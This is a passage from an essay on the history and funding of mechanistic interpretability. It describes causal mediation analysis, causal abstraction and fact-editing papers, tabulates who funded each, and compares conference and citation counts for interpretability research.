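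Both authors belong to the older community, and much of their evidence for the conflict comes from social media posts. They also sort papers into the two communities by the lead authors' background, so their claim that the label follows social ties is partly true by definition. Nanda's guide is better evidence because it doesn't depend on their sorting. Funding also crossed the divide between the two communities, since Open Philanthropy gave grants to David Bau's university lab at Northeastern.

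### Three candidates from universities

Causal mediation analysis, causal abstraction and fact editing are academic results that have a good claim to be on the list. All three rest on experiments that change a network's internals and observe the effect, so they are also mechanistic in the technical sense.

The first two appear on a list of eleven milestones in *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey from a Polish technical university. The list also includes superposition and the indirect-object-identification circuit paper, but not grokking, steering, attribution graphs or fact editing. However, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) singles out the fact-editing paper as an example of influential work that gives other researchers a method they can use.

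Statisticians use **causal mediation analysis** to work out how a cause produces its effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which then affects the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a network's neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1, about 94 times as high. To find out how much of this change passes through one neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the text but set that neuron to the value it would have had with "man".

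In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. But the neurons acted in combination, since their separate effects added up to only 4.0 on the researchers' scale, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Redwood's path patching is a more general version of this method.

The acknowledgments mention no government grant. Sebastian Gehrmann had a Siebel Fellowship, a private award, and Belinkov had support from Harvard's Mind, Brain, and Behavior Initiative. The title page lists Jesse Vig at Salesforce, but a footnote says Vig did the work at the Palo Alto Research Center, then owned by Xerox. Most of the other six authors were at Harvard, which presumably paid them.

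**Causal abstraction.** Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, offered a way to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. One might guess that it adds the first two and then the third:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and save the activations at the place that is supposed to hold the first sum, 4 + 5 = 9.
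2. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, and insert the saved activations at that place.
3. Check the answer. If the guess is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

If this works for every pair of inputs, that place in the network does the same job as the first sum in the algorithm. The researchers call the swap an interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching.

They then studied a version of Google's BERT that classified whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". It was right 88% of the time, against 46% for an older type of network. By swapping activations up to a million times per test, they found that BERT's internals matched parts of a logical algorithm on a substantial subset of examples, though far from all. Probes detected the relevant information almost everywhere they were applied, but the swaps showed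 that BERT used it in only a few places.

All four authors were at Stanford and acknowledge support "in part by faculty research grants from Facebook and Google", so company money helped fund this academic result. Stanford presumably paid the rest. A follow-up, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), got its current subtitle, "A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability", only in a later revision, which applied the newer label to the idea.

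**Editing facts.** Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They first ran GPT-2 XL normally, and it answered "Seattle". They then added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring the original activations in one place at a time to see which place brought "Seattle" back.

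Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations in one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came through the MLP layers.

To test this, the researchers tried to change facts by editing one MLP layer. They treated its weights *W* as a memory in which a key *k* (the subject) retrieves a value *v* (what the model associates with it). To store a new value, they replaced *W* with

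*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

where *C* describes which keys are common in ordinary text and *Λ* is chosen so that *Ŵk* = *v*. If *C* had no effect and every key had length 1, another subject's output would change in proportion to the overlap between its key and *k*. With no overlap, nothing would change. With an overlap of 0.3, that subject would receive 30% of the change, so closely related subjects are the hardest to protect.

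The team tested false facts on GPT-2 XL. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the desired answer.

| Test | Before editing | Ordinary retraining of one layer | The new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| New fact, reworded | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| Related subjects that should not change | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

The method edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's landmarks. Sharkey and colleagues cite two later critiques as signs that researchers had not yet found the right components to edit.

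The paper by Meng and colleagues has the most varied funding of the three:

- Open Philanthropy supported Kevin Meng, Bau and Belinkov with an AI alignment grant.
- DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, supported Meng and Bau through two programmes, one of them on explainable AI.
- The Israel Science Foundation, a public funder, supported Belinkov, who also had an Azrieli Foundation fellowship and a Viterbi Fellowship at the Technion.

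The fourth author, Alex Andonian, was at MIT, which presumably paid for his work. If each author counts equally and each share is split evenly among the funders named for that author, philanthropy accounts for 37.5% of the paper, and government agencies and universities for about 31% each. This estimate leaves out the other three authors' ordinary salaries. The acknowledgments also thank Antonio Torralba, Martin Wattenberg and Bill Ferguson for discussions, "financial support" and encouragement, but don't specify who provided the money.

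The timing of the Open Philanthropy grant is uncertain. The first version of the paper appeared in February 2022, but the round of alignment grants that included Bau is dated April. If the grant came from that round, it may have paid mostly for later work on the paper.

| Result | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis: Vig and colleagues | Harvard, Palo Alto Research Center, Siebel Fellowship, others | University funds, company revenue, donors | GPT-2, methods from statistics | Documented for two authors, inferred for the rest |
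| Causal abstraction: Geiger and colleagues | Stanford; Facebook and Google in part | University funds, company revenue | BERT, theory of causal models | Documented for the two companies, inferred for Stanford |
| Fact editing: Meng and colleagues | Open Philanthropy, DARPA, Israel Science Foundation, Azrieli Foundation, Technion, MIT | Donors, taxpayers, university funds | GPT-2 XL, causal mediation analysis | Documented for three authors, inferred for Andonian |

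### What the newer community added

The celebrated results added to earlier academic work. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves write that the research on induction heads went beyond earlier studies, which had described predictable attention heads one by one, by explaining how two heads work together. The toy models of superposition gave a concrete account of why one neuron responds to unrelated things, which had been a problem for earlier research on single neurons. Academics had already tried sparse dictionaries on a language model, but nobody had extracted millions of features from a commercial one.

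The newcomers also made the field popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with its recent growth and warn established researchers not to take the newcomers' energy and resources for granted. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash eventually led both sides to re-examine and combine their methods.

This is a good defence of the individual results but a weaker one of the list as a whole. Explaining how two attention heads cooperate is a scientific advance whoever pays for it, but money can buy popularity through fellowships, workshops and well-designed websites. If results count as landmarks because they are well known, a survey of who paid for them will tend to pick out the funders who were best at publicising work.

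### Counting papers and citations

Mosbach and colleagues measured academic research on interpretability. They counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing. The interpretability track grew faster than any other track that had existed since 2020. They also built a citation network of 185,384 papers and found that most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year.

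Citations don't prove that the work changed how people build models. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the field, most of whom thought progress would have been slower but still possible without interpretability research. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

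Counts based on the label give much smaller numbers. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) searched five leading AI conferences by topic and found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 total was about 0.5% of the 19,800 papers those conferences accepted that year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, but they warn that such searches miss blog posts and papers that don't use the term.

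In 2023, two language conferences published about twelve times as many interpretability papers as five leading AI conferences published with the label. The comparison is rough because Mosbach and colleagues use a broad definition that includes studies of a model's behaviour, and only ACL is in both counts. Their figures also leave out blogs and general machine learning conferences, where most of the landmark papers appeared. Still, the label clearly covered only a small part of the research on how language models work. Some of the growth in its use since then is probably older kinds of research under a new name.

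### How three more results change the balance

The table counts a payer if it funded at least part of a landmark paper. Most of the underlying entries are inferred from affiliations. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have two landmark papers each, and funding part of either one is enough.

| Payer | Original eight | With the three added |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 of 8 | 7 of 11 |
| Universities | 5 of 8 | 8 of 11 |
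| AI safety donors | 4 of 8 | 5 of 11 |
| Government research agencies | 0 of 8 | 1 of 11 |

Universities gain most from the additions, and a government agency appears among the funders for the first time. Companies' share barely falls by this measure, because they also helped fund two of the academic papers. Their lead shrinks if only main funders are counted. Anthropic was the main funder, or one of two, for four of the original eight results (50%). It funded none of the additions, so its share falls to 36%.

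Adding academic work brings in less public money than one might expect. Harvard and Stanford are private universities, and only the fact-editing paper lists a public agency as a funder. That paper also received money from Open Philanthropy, which had funded Redwood and several other groups behind the original eight landmarks.

Three hand-picked papers can't show how much public funding the original list leaves out. Gnewuch and colleagues' study of acknowledgments suggests it could be a lot, since about half of the papers it covered named a public or non-profit funder. A better test would be to read the funding statements in a random sample of the 477 interpretability papers that Mosbach and colleagues collected from ACL and EMNLP. The answer might be mixed, since the funders of their own paper include Chile's national AI centre, the German research ministry and Samsung.
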